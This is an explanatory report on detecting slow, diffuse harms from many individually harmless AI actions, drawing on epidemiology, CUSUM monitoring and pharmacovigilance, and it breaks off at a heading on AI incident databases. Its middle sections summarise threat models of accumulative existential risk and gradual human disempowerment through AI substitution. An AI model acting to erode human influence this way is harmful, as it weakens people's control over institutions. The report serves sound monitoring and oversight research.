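# Detecting slow, widespread harms from many individually harmless AI actions

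## What diffuse harms are and why checking single actions misses them

A diffuse harm comes from many actions, none of them clearly harmful alone, and becomes visible only when those actions are considered together. City smog is an example, since one car journey has no measurable effect on anyone's lungs but a few million journeys a day do measurable damage. AI systems now write, recommend, buy and file things for a very large number of people, and some of the harm they do may be diffuse.

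Much of the concern is about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing, buying, writing code or sending messages. Most current agents are built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a loop in which the model produces a next step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses a looser definition that includes ordinary chatbots, since these usually come with tools such as web search. The looser definition is more useful for diffuse harm, because a small action adds to the total whether the AI or a person takes the final step.

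One of three recurring examples is environmental. A single request to an AI system uses a little electricity, and generating that electricity emits a little pollution. No single request makes anyone ill, but years of requests may add to illness and warming.

A trading or lending agent may make a decision that its owner could defend. If many agents make the same decision at the same moment, they may turn a market dip into a crash.

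Informational harms affect what people read and think. An assistant may give a million people sound but very similar answers, and the range of text and ideas available to the public may narrow as a result.

Deliberately splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts is a different problem from diffuse harm, because a plan connects the parts and an investigator can look for the planner.

The vocabulary for studying diffuse harm comes largely from epidemiology. In an invented example, a city's benefits office begins to answer applications late, some time after residents started writing them with AI assistants. Exposure is contact with AI systems or their effects. Investigators can measure it for a person, firm, market or place, and here it might be the share of applications that an assistant drafted. The outcome is the thing that may suffer, here the number of weeks an applicant waits,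 and investigators measure it separately from the AI's own behaviour. A resident who has never used an AI system waits in the same queue, and so has ambient exposure, meaning exposure through shared surroundings or institutions. The baseline is the expected wait without the assistants. The denominator is the number of people, uses or actions that could have produced the harm. Investigators need it to interpret a count, because 500 late decisions would be a serious problem among 1,000 applications but a minor one among a million.

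Latency is the time between an exposure and its measurable effect. Here it is perhaps some months, while the office uses up its spare capacity. If waits have grown most in the districts where AI use has grown most, that is a signal, a statistical pattern that justifies investigation but does not prove a cause. The pattern could instead come from confounding, a misleading association that arises when something else affects both exposure and outcome. A wave of layoffs, for example, would send more people to the benefits office and give them a reason to try an AI assistant.

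### A check that every action passes

*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) argues that current safety work prioritises properties of the model, such as its reliability, its toxicity and what it refuses to do. A deployer (the organisation that uses a model, as distinct from the provider, the company that makes it available) may add a check on each action. The natural quantity to check is expected harm, the probability that the action goes wrong times the size of the resulting harm. Any sensible check would stop the action in Kasirzadeh's (2024) sample calculation, from *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, where a 1% chance of wrong medical advice, times an average liability claim of $500,000, comes to $5,000 per consultation.

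Now take an agent that pays bills and renews subscriptions, and assume that one action in 10,000 costs somebody $500.

Expected harm per action = 1/10,000 × $500 = $0.05

Few people would call a deployer reckless for blocking only actions with more than $10 of expected harm. That threshold allows an action with $0.05 of expected harm, but if the agent and its copies take it a billion times, the total expected harm is $50 million.

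Total expected harm = 1,000,000,000 × $0.05 = $50 million

That is 100,000 losses of $500 each. Großmann (2026) makes the general point in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that even a very small failure rate produces many failures over millions of uses, so making single failures rare is not enough.

A stricter threshold for single actions wouldn't solve the problem. To hold the total harm under $1 million, the deployer would have to block any action with an expected harm above a tenth of a cent, which means telling a one-in-400,000 chance of losing $500 from a one-in-500,000 chance. The deployer can't estimate such small probabilities by examining one action, only by counting losses over many actions and dividing by the number of actions. Checking single actions would therefore still require measuring the total.

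A $50 million loss also doesn't show by itself that the deployer should have blocked the actions. If each of the billion actions saves its user ten cents' worth of time, the total benefit is $100 million, and the deployer may have been right to allow them, although the people who gain may not be the people who lose. How the loss is spread affects whether anyone reports it. Incident databases depend on complaints, and some people will complain if 100,000 of them each lose $500. If every action instead costs somebody five cents, the total loss is the same, but nobody loses enough to complain.

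### Four ways of accumulating

In the case of the bill-paying agent, the total harm is the number of actions times the average harm per action, though not all harms add up this simply. Kasirzadeh compares slow AI risks with greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but together they change the climate.

Some diffuse harms appear only past a threshold. Suppose a benefits office can handle 1,000 applications a week. Up to that number, one more application delays nobody. At 1,100, the backlog grows by 100 a week, and after a year 5,200 applications are waiting, more than five weeks' work. The extra 100 applications a week cause the backlog, but nothing in any single application distinguishes it from the rest. Many institutions have relied on the tedium of forms to keep demand within their capacity, and, as Großmann notes, AI can remove that friction.

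This may already be happening. Schmitz and colleagues screened 2,288 government services in 12 countries and kept 84 cases, in 11 jurisdictions, where demand had changed, AI could plausibly explain the change, and an official or a reputable outside source had named AI as a cause. For example, some German social courts attributed most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. The evidence that AI caused these changes is weak, and Schmitz and colleagues don't claim that it did. Demand for public services rises for many reasons, and only some of the surges in the dozen services whose volumes they chart begin around the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

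Feedback can also cause diffuse harm. Großmann takes an example from a 2018 study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. A model sends more police to a district, the police observe more crime there, and the model uses those observations to send still more police. Each dispatch looks reasonable given the data available at the time, but the loop can keep escalating even if the police record crime accurately, because they record it only where they are sent.

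The remaining way is for many systems to make the same choice. Suppose 1,000 funds each have a 1% chance of selling a certain bond on a given day. If they decide independently, about ten sell, and the market barely moves. If they all run on one model, nobody sells on most days, and everybody sells on one day in a hundred. Both cases average ten sales a day. This is usually called *monoculture*, a term *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) applies to a market dominated by one or a few models, where a subtle flaw turns up everywhere. Many agents already share the same underlying models, and according to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), their actions are often more correlated than the human actions they replace. Correlated errors also make a harm harder to measure.

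This distinction affects which remedies work. If harms simply add up, halving the number of actions halves the harm. If harm starts only above a threshold, cutting the number of actions by a tenth may remove all of it. A feedback loop is easier to stop early, and the trouble with the 1,000 funds would shrink if they used different models, even if they traded just as much. The distinction also affects whether checking single actions can work. In the bill-paying case, each action had a correct harm figure, even if nobody could see it. But in the benefits office, the harm of one application depends on how many others arrive that week, which an inspector can't learn from the application alone.

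### From railway tickets to AI agents

The economist Alfred Kahn described the pattern in 1966, using a railway as his example. The passenger train to Ithaca, New York, was slow but ran in all weathers. Travellers went by car, bus or plane when they could and relied on the train when they couldn't. In May 1959 the railway, short of revenue, closed the service, which dismayed people even though most of them had stopped riding it regularly. Each traveller had only decided how to make a single trip, but the railway had to use the total of those decisions to judge whether to keep the line open.

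Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions". Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reprints a passage in which he argues that a hundred consumers who each choose an option would not necessarily have voted for the large outcome their choices bring about. The consumer can fall victim to "the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises his sovereignty". To test whether anything had gone wrong, Kahn proposed asking each resident what they would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the train, and comparing the answer with what they actually spent on it.

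Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied the idea to ecology. Almost half the marshland on the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of conversions of small tracts, and nobody decided on the loss as a whole. Drainage canals, roads and wells, added one at a time, damaged the Everglades in the same way. Odum wanted stronger decision-making at the higher levels of government and more scientists who study whole systems, but was pessimistic about getting either. The argument is weakest where Odum supposes, without a survey, that the public would probably have voted to keep the marshes. Kahn had at least said what such a survey would need to ask.

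Four decades later, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) applied similar reasoning to AI in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They treat agency as a matter of degree and name four properties that increase it. The system receives a goal without instructions for reaching it (underspecification); its actions affect the world with no person in between (directness of impact); it behaves as if it had a measurable objective (goal-directedness); and its decisions depend on one another over long periods (long-term planning). The harms they anticipate include systemic ones, which pervade a society, and delayed ones, which take time to appear. Low-stakes decisions can cause both. The paper points to evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm might have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the US.

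Agents change Kahn's story by increasing the supply of small decisions. A traveller makes a few trips a month and has to think about each, whereas an agent's action costs very little and no person has to consider it.

Two works extend the idea to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Writers on that subject have usually pictured one decisive event. Kasirzadeh also proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken economies and institutions until a triggering event causes a collapse with no recovery. The case for it rests largely on a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and job losses make one another worse. The thought experiment shows how such a collapse could happen, but not how likely it is. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds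 lie, which is what anyone watching for the collapse would most want to know.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how harm could build up without a trigger. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Labour's share of US GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century. If AI takes over the work, firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that don't, and households lose their main source of spending power. States funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens. Each shift makes the others easier, and none requires an AI system to seek power or coordinate with another.

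The argument depends on whether AI will come to substitute for people across nearly all cognitive work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people other things to do, and a reader who expects AI to do the same can reject the argument at this point. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder variant in which people stay wealthy in absolute terms and GDP grows while they gradually lose influence. Anyone who had chosen GDP as the outcome to monitor would not detect that loss.

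### Why such harms are hard to see

Diffuse harm deserves attention even when it doesn't end in catastrophe. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) ask why it gets so little. They define accumulative AI risk as risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of people's interactions with AI. This includes one person talking to one assistant for months, as well as institutions relying on similar recommendations in case after case.

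They give three reasons for its low visibility. The first is salience. A reviewer can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a slow change in someone's confidence, or in their willingness to hear another view, leaves no equally clear trace. The second is attribution, which is difficult because people bring their own histories. If someone grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the isolation may have led them to use it, or both. The third is measurement. A test of outputs has a clear target and a scoring procedure that anyone can repeat, while researchers studying people have to choose an outcome, a duration and a baseline, and the average result may hide a subgroup that fares badly.

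*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also warns that AI may weaken the ways people and institutions report, contest and correct errors, and that even modest error rates can then make institutions fragile over time. Such a harm would get harder to find the longer it went on.

Li and colleagues use the term *trajectory neglect* for underestimating harms that depend on histories of use when safety assessments put vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents first. Their Trajectory Neglect Thesis holds that current safety work risks doing this. In it, they reject only one inference, that sustained use is safe because a sample of answers contains no unacceptable ones, and they do not rank slow harms above sudden ones.

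They also insist that repeated use is not itself evidence of harm. People often ask for advice because they want to change what they believe or do, repetition helps them learn, and research on AI companions has found that users feel temporarily less lonely after a session. An assessment therefore has to name an adverse outcome and justify that choice before examining whether AI use is related to it.

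## How small an effect can be detected, and how soon

Once investigators have chosen an adverse outcome to track, they have to distinguish a real change in it from chance. Suppose that 1% of people who don't use AI assistants develop some illness in a year, and that the rate among users is 1.05%. That is one extra case for every 2,000 users, too few for a doctor to notice. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) note in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Among 100 million users, the same rise would mean 50,000 extra cases a year.

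### Comparing two rates

If investigators study n users and n non-users, the rates they observe will differ by chance from the true rates, p1 and p2. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of the resulting error in the difference between the two rates.

SE = √([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n)

Investigators conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false positive, which means declaring a difference when none exists. The observed difference then has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real difference, and the usual target is 80%. To reach that target, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, so that the observed difference falls below the threshold only one time in five. The true difference must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives the formula in Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), *Sample size determination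 across study designs in health professions education research*.

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

For a rise from 1% to 1.05%:

n per group = 7.85 × 0.02029 / 0.0005² ≈ 637,000

The study needs about 640,000 people in each group. Detecting a doubling of the rate, from 1% to 2%, would take only about 2,300 per group, but detecting a rise from 1% to 1.01% would take nearly 16 million, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates.

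The 5% false-positive rate and 80% power are choices. Naqvi and colleagues trace the 80% to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who treated a false positive as about four times as serious as a missed effect and offered this as a default for behavioural research. A regulator worried about harm to millions of people might weigh the two errors differently. Raising the power to 90% takes about 850,000 people per group.

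### Why bias usually sets the limit

A company with 100 million users can easily find 640,000 of them to study. At that scale, the main obstacle is usually bias, meaning error that does not shrink as the sample grows. Parikh and colleagues point out that adolescents prone to depression may seek out chatbots for support. Suppose these adolescents have a 2% chance of a new depressive episode and others have a 1% chance. If they make up 10% of non-users and 15% of users, the rate of new episodes will be 1.10% among non-users and 1.15% among users, even if chatbots have no effect. A larger sample would make the estimate of this gap more precise but would not remove the gap.

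Medical research has many findings of this size. *Risk factors and interventions with statistically significant tiny effects* (Siontis and Ioannidis, 2011) collected 51 published results in which the rate in one group was between 0.95 and 1.05 times the rate in the other. All were statistically significant, and the studies of risk factors had a median of about 113,000 participants. Siontis and Ioannidis concluded that even minimal bias could eliminate most of the effects. The original investigators had expressed no concern about 28 of the 51 results.

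*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where the correct figure was available. A survey run through Facebook gathered about 250,000 responses a week on COVID-19 vaccination. By mid-May 2021 it overestimated the share of US adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points, while a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by about 4 points. Bradley and colleagues split the error of a survey average into three factors.

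Error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population. The correlation between a person's outcome and whether that person is in the data is ρ. With 250 million adults, 250,000 responses and an outcome that half of the population has, σ is 0.5, and a correlation of only 0.01 produces an error of 16 percentage points. A random sample of ten people would typically have an error about as large, and Bradley and colleagues estimate that the Facebook survey was no more accurate than such a sample in April 2021.

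The stated margin of error doesn't reveal the bias, because it measures only chance error and shrinks as responses accumulate. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), on a poll for the 2024 US presidential election, shows that if the correlation and the sampled share of the population stay fixed, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size.

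*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, argues that large surveys can still help track trends and allocate resources between places. This works if the bias stays constant, because it then cancels out of the comparison. In the vaccine data, however, the Facebook survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May. Assuming constant bias is also risky for AI, because the mix of people who use it keeps changing.

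### Watching one series over time

Someone monitoring for diffuse harm may get a new figure every week and want to know soon after it starts to rise. The simplest rule raises an alarm when one week's figure is extreme. It catches sudden jumps but tends to miss small, lasting shifts because it ignores earlier weeks. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, sums across weeks. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures by Bourazas (2026), gives the version for an upward shift.

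S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

In the benefits office example, the average wait each week is normally 40 days, with a standard deviation of 4 days. The monitor converts each week's average into z_t, its distance above normal in standard deviations, so a week that averages 43 days gives a z_t of 0.75. The monitor adds z_t to the running sum S and subtracts a fixed allowance, k. While nothing has changed, z_t averages zero, so subtracting k tends to lower S. The monitor resets S to zero whenever it would fall below zero, so that a run of good weeks cannot mask a later rise. It raises an alarm when S exceeds the threshold h.

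The best allowance, k, is half the shift the monitor is meant to detect. For a rise of half a standard deviation, which is two days here, k is 0.25 standard deviations. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of weeks before an alarm.

Weeks ≈ [exp(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1] / (2k²)

With h = 8 and no real change, 2k(h + 1.166) is 4.58.

Weeks between false alarms ≈ (97.8 − 4.58 − 1) / 0.125 ≈ 740

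The same formula gives the detection time after a real shift if we replace k with k minus the shift, which here is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25.

Weeks to detection ≈ (0.01 + 4.58 − 1) / 0.125 ≈ 29

The chart therefore takes about 29 weeks to detect the two-day rise and raises a false alarm about once every 14 years. A rule that raises an alarm whenever a single week is more than three standard deviations above normal would give false alarms equally often, but would take about 161 weeks to detect the same rise.

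Bourazas demonstrates the difference with 20 simulated samples, the last ten drawn after a small upward shift. No single sample crosses the three-standard-deviation limit. The CUSUM, with k = 0.25 and h = 5.597, is 4.14 after the second shifted sample. The next sample adds 2.90 − 0.25, which brings the sum to 6.79, above h, and raises the alarm. The last time the sum was zero also gives an estimate of when the shift began, which investigators could compare with a product's release date. In the demonstration, this estimate is three samples too early.

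Raising h makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. At h = 12, false alarms come about every 110 years and detection takes about 45 weeks. Detection slows only modestly because, as *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains in work on detecting when a language model starts making things up, the evidence needed for an alarm grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. The same theory sets a minimum detection delay when false alarms have to be very rare, and CUSUM reaches it. Smaller shifts still take a long time to detect, and a chart designed for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, with the same false-alarm rate, needs about 75 weeks.

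All these figures assume that the monitor knows the normal average and that each week is independent of the last. A queue breaks the second assumption, because a backlog carries over. In an example from Bourazas, a chart designed to produce a false alarm every 200 observations produces one every 38 if half of each deviation carries over into the next observation. The usual remedy is to model the normal dependence between weeks and run the chart on whatever the model doesn't predict.

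### Watching a thousand series

Nobody knows in advance where a diffuse harm will appear, so a monitor might watch 1,000 series, covering many outcomes in many places. If each series produces a false alarm every 740 weeks on average, all of them together produce 1,000/740 = 1.35 false alarms a week, or about 70 a year. Analysts who repeatedly test health records have the same problem.

One correction is to use a stricter threshold. For a single round of tests, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 1,000 comparisons has to pass at 0.005%. For weekly charts, limiting false alarms to one a year across all 1,000 series allows each series one every 52,000 weeks. This requires a threshold h of about 16.4, which lengthens detection from 29 weeks to about 62.

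A monitor who can tolerate some false alarms may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that when monitoring has no end date, controlling this rate requires the threshold to keep rising, so a harm that begins late can take a long time to detect. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) instead uses error over patience, a measure that weighs errors against how long the monitoring has run.

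Harold Shipman was a British family doctor whom a public inquiry found to have killed at least 215 patients. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes a feasibility study that ran CUSUM charts on 1,009 family doctors for 1993 to 1999. Twelve of them, including Shipman, set off an alarm. The other 11 probably did so because a large share of their patients' deaths occurred in care homes. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore regard the charts as a screening tool, whose alarms should lead to a cautious investigation.

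Shipman also caused an unusually large number of excess deaths. *Routine mortality monitoring for detecting mass murder in UK general practice* (2008) modelled three years of CUSUM monitoring. The monitoring reliably caught more than half of killers only if they caused ten excess deaths a year, and the false alarm rate exceeded 15%.

England has run a larger system for hospitals since 2007. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports that the system tracks 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures, with a 0.1% yearly chance of a false alarm on each chart. If all 154 hospital trusts had a chart for every group, there would be about 19 false alarms a year. The system generated 860 alerts in nine and a half years, or about 90 a year, so chance could account for roughly a fifth of the alerts.

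Cecil and colleagues also checked what happened after 204 of the alerts. The national regulator pursued three-quarters of them, and in 69% of the pursued cases the hospital found care that it could improve. Without similar reviews at hospitals that had no alert, it is hard to tell how well the alerts identify poor care. The process was also slow, with alert letters going out a median of 15 weeks after deaths crossed the threshold and investigations with case reviews taking a median of about a year.

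### Actions that share a model

The calculations for two groups assume that people are independent of each other, but actions by copies of one model are not. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) compares a shared model to shared genes, because agents with the same model still develop different histories as they work. Statisticians measure how similar actions within a cluster are with the intraclass correlation, r, which is the share of all variation in an outcome that lies between clusters. Here, a cluster is a set of m actions that run on the same model. Each action varies on its own but also tends to move with the other m − 1, so the variance of the cluster's average is larger than it would be if the actions were independent, by a factor called the design effect.

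Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing m by the design effect gives the number of independent actions that would carry the same information. For example, m could be a million actions and r only 0.001.

Design effect = 1 + 999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,001

Effective number of actions = 1,000,000 / 1,001 ≈ 1,000

Ten million actions would also be worth about 1,000, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

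Adding more models improves detection much more than adding more actions from each model. Guittet, Giraudeau and Ravaud (2005), in *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, calculate the limit for medical trials that assign whole clinics or districts to a treatment. With five clusters on each side and a correlation within clusters above 0.019, no number of patients gives 80% power to detect an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. The same limit would apply to comparing five models that have a certain feature with five that lack it, even with unlimited records from each.

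Correlation between harms also makes their total vary more. Each action of the bill-paying agent had a one-in-10,000 chance of costing somebody $500. A million independent actions would cause about 100 losses, with a standard deviation of 10. If r is 0.001, the average is still 100, but the standard deviation rises to 10 × √1,001, or about 316. Since the number of losses can't be negative, a spread that wide usually means that most batches of a million actions cause few losses and an occasional batch causes many hundreds. An insurer who had seen only batches with few losses would set the premium too low.

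Shared models affect alarms in a similar way. If the 1,000 series all depend on one model, false alarms still average 1.35 a week, but they tend to arrive in bunches, which are easy to mistake for a widespread harm.

### Latency while adoption is growing

Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts to smoke. Suppose an AI-related harm takes three years to appear, while the number of users doubles every year. Then only one user in eight has used the system for at least three years. If 1.4% of these long-term users suffer the harm in a year, compared with 1% of everyone else, the rate among all users is 1.05%, and a comparison of users with non-users requires the same 640,000 people per group. If the records show when each person started, investigators can compare long-term users alone with non-users, which requires only about 12,000 people per group.

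Even if the system gained no new users, the yearly number of extra cases would grow eightfold over the next three years, as recent users reached their third year. The product would probably have changed by then. Parikh and colleagues note that the most rigorous studies of AI's effects tested earlier generations of models, and that a chatbot can change between measurements.

The CUSUM also takes longer to detect a gradual rise. Suppose the two-day increase in waits builds up evenly over a year. Ignoring chance variation, the sum starts to climb only after 26 weeks, when the shift exceeds k, and reaches 8 after about 71 weeks. By the same calculation, it would reach 8 after 32 weeks if the full increase happened at once. A monitor who recalculates the normal wait every year from recent data may never get an alarm, because the baseline rises along with the harm.

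### When everyone is exposed

Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, distinguished why some individuals in a population fall ill from why the population has the rate of illness it has, two questions that epidemiologists often merge. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he argued, researchers comparing patients with healthy people would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would raise everyone's risk, but only differences in susceptibility would separate the sick from the healthy. He also reported that the softness of local water was clearly related to deaths from heart and circulatory disease across the UK, but not within Scotland, where all the water is soft and so varies much less.

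Ambient exposure to AI creates the same difficulty. If AI-written applications lengthen the wait at the benefits office from six weeks to ten, users and non-users of assistants both wait ten weeks, so comparing the two groups shows no effect.

For harms that affect only users, comparing users with non-users becomes less informative as non-users become scarce. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.05% requires at least 310,000 non-users, even with data on an unlimited number of users. The remaining non-users may also be unusual. In a US survey that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 73% of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree.

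Investigators can still compare heavy users with light users, although people may use AI heavily because they already have the problem under study. They can also compare whole populations that differ in exposure. Many epidemiologists distrust these population comparisons because of the ecological fallacy, which is assuming that a pattern between groups also holds between individuals. For example, a country with more smokers could have more lung cancer even if the smokers were not the ones getting it.

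In *Economic and social determinants of disease*, a commentary on Rose, Marmot defends comparisons between places for exposures that people share. If children are ill less often in villages with clean water, studying why one child in a village fell ill and another did not may miss the main question of why the villages differ. These comparisons are harder for AI because, as Parikh and colleagues point out, a single model update can change exposure for millions of people wherever they live.

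Investigators can also compare a population with its own past, if they can account for whatever else changed and have measurements from before the exposure spread. A benefits office that starts recording waiting times only after most residents have begun using assistants will have no earlier baseline.

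## Reports of harm from users, journalists and the public

If nobody measured an outcome before the exposure spread, investigators may have to start from people's reports. Drug regulators have worked this way since the 1960s. Trials are usually too small and too short to reveal a medicine's rare side effects, so regulators collect reports from doctors and patients who suspect that a medicine caused an illness. These voluntary reports are a mainstay of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale.

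A database of reports omits people who took a medicine and stayed well, so analysts can't use it to work out how often the medicine makes people ill. But they can check whether an outcome makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one product, a method called disproportionality analysis.

### Comparing reports with other reports

Suppose a regulator holds 1,000 reports on one medicine, 40 of which mention liver failure, and 100,000 reports on all other medicines, 1,000 of which mention it.

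| | Reports naming liver failure | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| This medicine | a = 40 | b = 960 | 1,000 |
| All other medicines | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 | 100,000 |

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual measures of disproportionality. One is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which divides an outcome's share of the reports on one medicine by its share of the reports on other medicines.

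PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = 4% / 1% = 4.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds, the number of reports that name the outcome divided by the number that don't.

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = (40/960) / (1,000/99,000) ≈ 4.1

The information component (IC) compares the observed number of reports, O, with the number expected, E, if liver failure were as common among reports on this medicine as in the whole database. Here E is 1,000 × 1,040 / 101,000, or about 10.3.

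IC = log2((O + 0.5)/(E + 0.5)) = log2(40.5/10.8) ≈ 1.9

An IC of zero means that reports match expectation, and each extra unit means a doubling of the ratio of observed to expected reports. The added 0.5 guards against false alarms when E is tiny, as *Pharmacovigilance of triazole antifungal agents* explains. If one report arrives when 0.05 were expected by chance, the raw ratio is 20, but adding 0.5 to both numbers lowers it to 2.7.

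A common rule flags a product and an outcome if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2, and the chi-square statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, is at least 4. The liver reports easily meet all three criteria. But the PRR doesn't mean that people who take this medicine are four times as likely to suffer liver failure, because it also depends on how many reports the medicine receives for other problems. If 500 of the 960 other reports concerned a rash, and the manufacturer had prevented them by removing the ingredient that caused it, the 40 liver reports would be 8% of the total and the PRR would be 8, even though the number of liver failure cases hadn't changed.

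Cutroneo and colleagues complain that many published analyses mistakenly treat reporting ratios as risks. They regard a high ratio as a first screen, after which someone has to check whether the effect is already known and read the individual case histories.

### What voluntary reports catch

Many countries set up their reporting systems after thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and that many women took for nausea in early pregnancy. In December 1961 *The Lancet* printed a letter from the Australian obstetrician William McBride, who had seen severe malformations in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, compared with about 1.5% normally. He asked whether other doctors had seen the same. The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz already suspected the drug, and the manufacturer had withdrawn it in West Germany that November. Many of the children had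 hands or feet attached almost directly to the trunk, a defect so rare that a few cases at one hospital could alarm a doctor. Even so, the drug had been on sale for four years and had harmed some 10,000 children. Doctors would probably not have reported it at all if it had instead increased ordinary miscarriages by a tenth.

Regulators moved much faster in 1999 over RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The US had licensed it on 31 August 1998. A few infants in the trials had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into the next and blocks it. There were too few cases to rule out chance, but according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, officials added a search term for the condition to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, the US database of voluntary reports. By 7 July 1999 the database held 15 cases,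 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported in *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. On 16 July, CDC recommended that doctors stop using the vaccine.

On their own, the 15 cases were weak evidence. The CDC estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses, and *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* puts the normal rate at 18 to 56 cases per 100,000 infants a year. At that rate, roughly 5 to 16 cases would occur by chance in the week after a dose.

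1,500,000 × (18 to 56)/100,000 × 1/52 ≈ 5 to 16

The reports justified a closer look, and CDC ran two large investigations with state and local health departments. One estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

The link had been easy to suspect because the cases came soon after vaccination. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* reviews the evidence and gives the risk as more than 30 times normal between three and seven days after the first dose. A surgeon who operates on an infant four days after a vaccination has reason to connect the two.

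### Why common, slow outcomes escape

People don't report most suspected harms. At no more than three doses per infant, 1.5 million doses of RotaShield would have reached at least 500,000 infants. If the vaccine caused one extra case per 10,000 infants, it would have caused at least 50 extra cases. Only 15 reports had arrived by early July, and some of those infants would have fallen ill without the vaccine.

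Publicity then changes who reports. According to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*, confirmed cases had risen to 101 by the October withdrawal. In July, CDC had advised doctors to stop giving the vaccine, and the extra risk fell mainly in the two weeks after a dose, so most of the additional reports were probably of older cases, submitted after people heard the news. An analyst who saw only monthly totals might have mistaken these reports for a rise in the vaccine's risk. Reporting also varies by place. In *Global epidemiology of vaccine-associated intussusception in children and adolescents, 1968 to 2024*, 74% of 11,152 reports came from the Americas and 0.5% from Africa.

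A large number of reports about one product can also hide a signal for another, an effect called masking. Suppose a scandal over a different medicine brings in 3,000 more reports of liver failure. Liver failure now makes up 4,000 of the 103,000 reports on other medicines, or 3.9%, and the PRR for the original medicine falls from 4.0 to about 1.0. AI products with a common fault would mask one another in the same way. If every assistant made its users equally lonely, loneliness would make up a similar share of the complaints about each, and no product would stand out.

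The missing denominator matters most when use is growing. Sales figures can fill part of this gap, as the dose count did for RotaShield.

The biggest obstacle to detecting diffuse harm through reports is that someone must first suspect the product. In the earlier example of an illness whose yearly rate rises from 1% to 1.05%, the product causes only one in 21 of its users' cases, and nothing distinguishes that case from the other 20. Even if reports exactly reflected the true rates, the ratio would be 1.05, far below the threshold of 2. Heart attacks are also common, and settling whether the painkiller Vioxx caused them took other kinds of data. Cutroneo and colleagues consider voluntary reports best for serious events that are rare but often caused by drugs, though they also count late-onset reactions among the targets of disproportionality analysis.

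### Incident databases for AI

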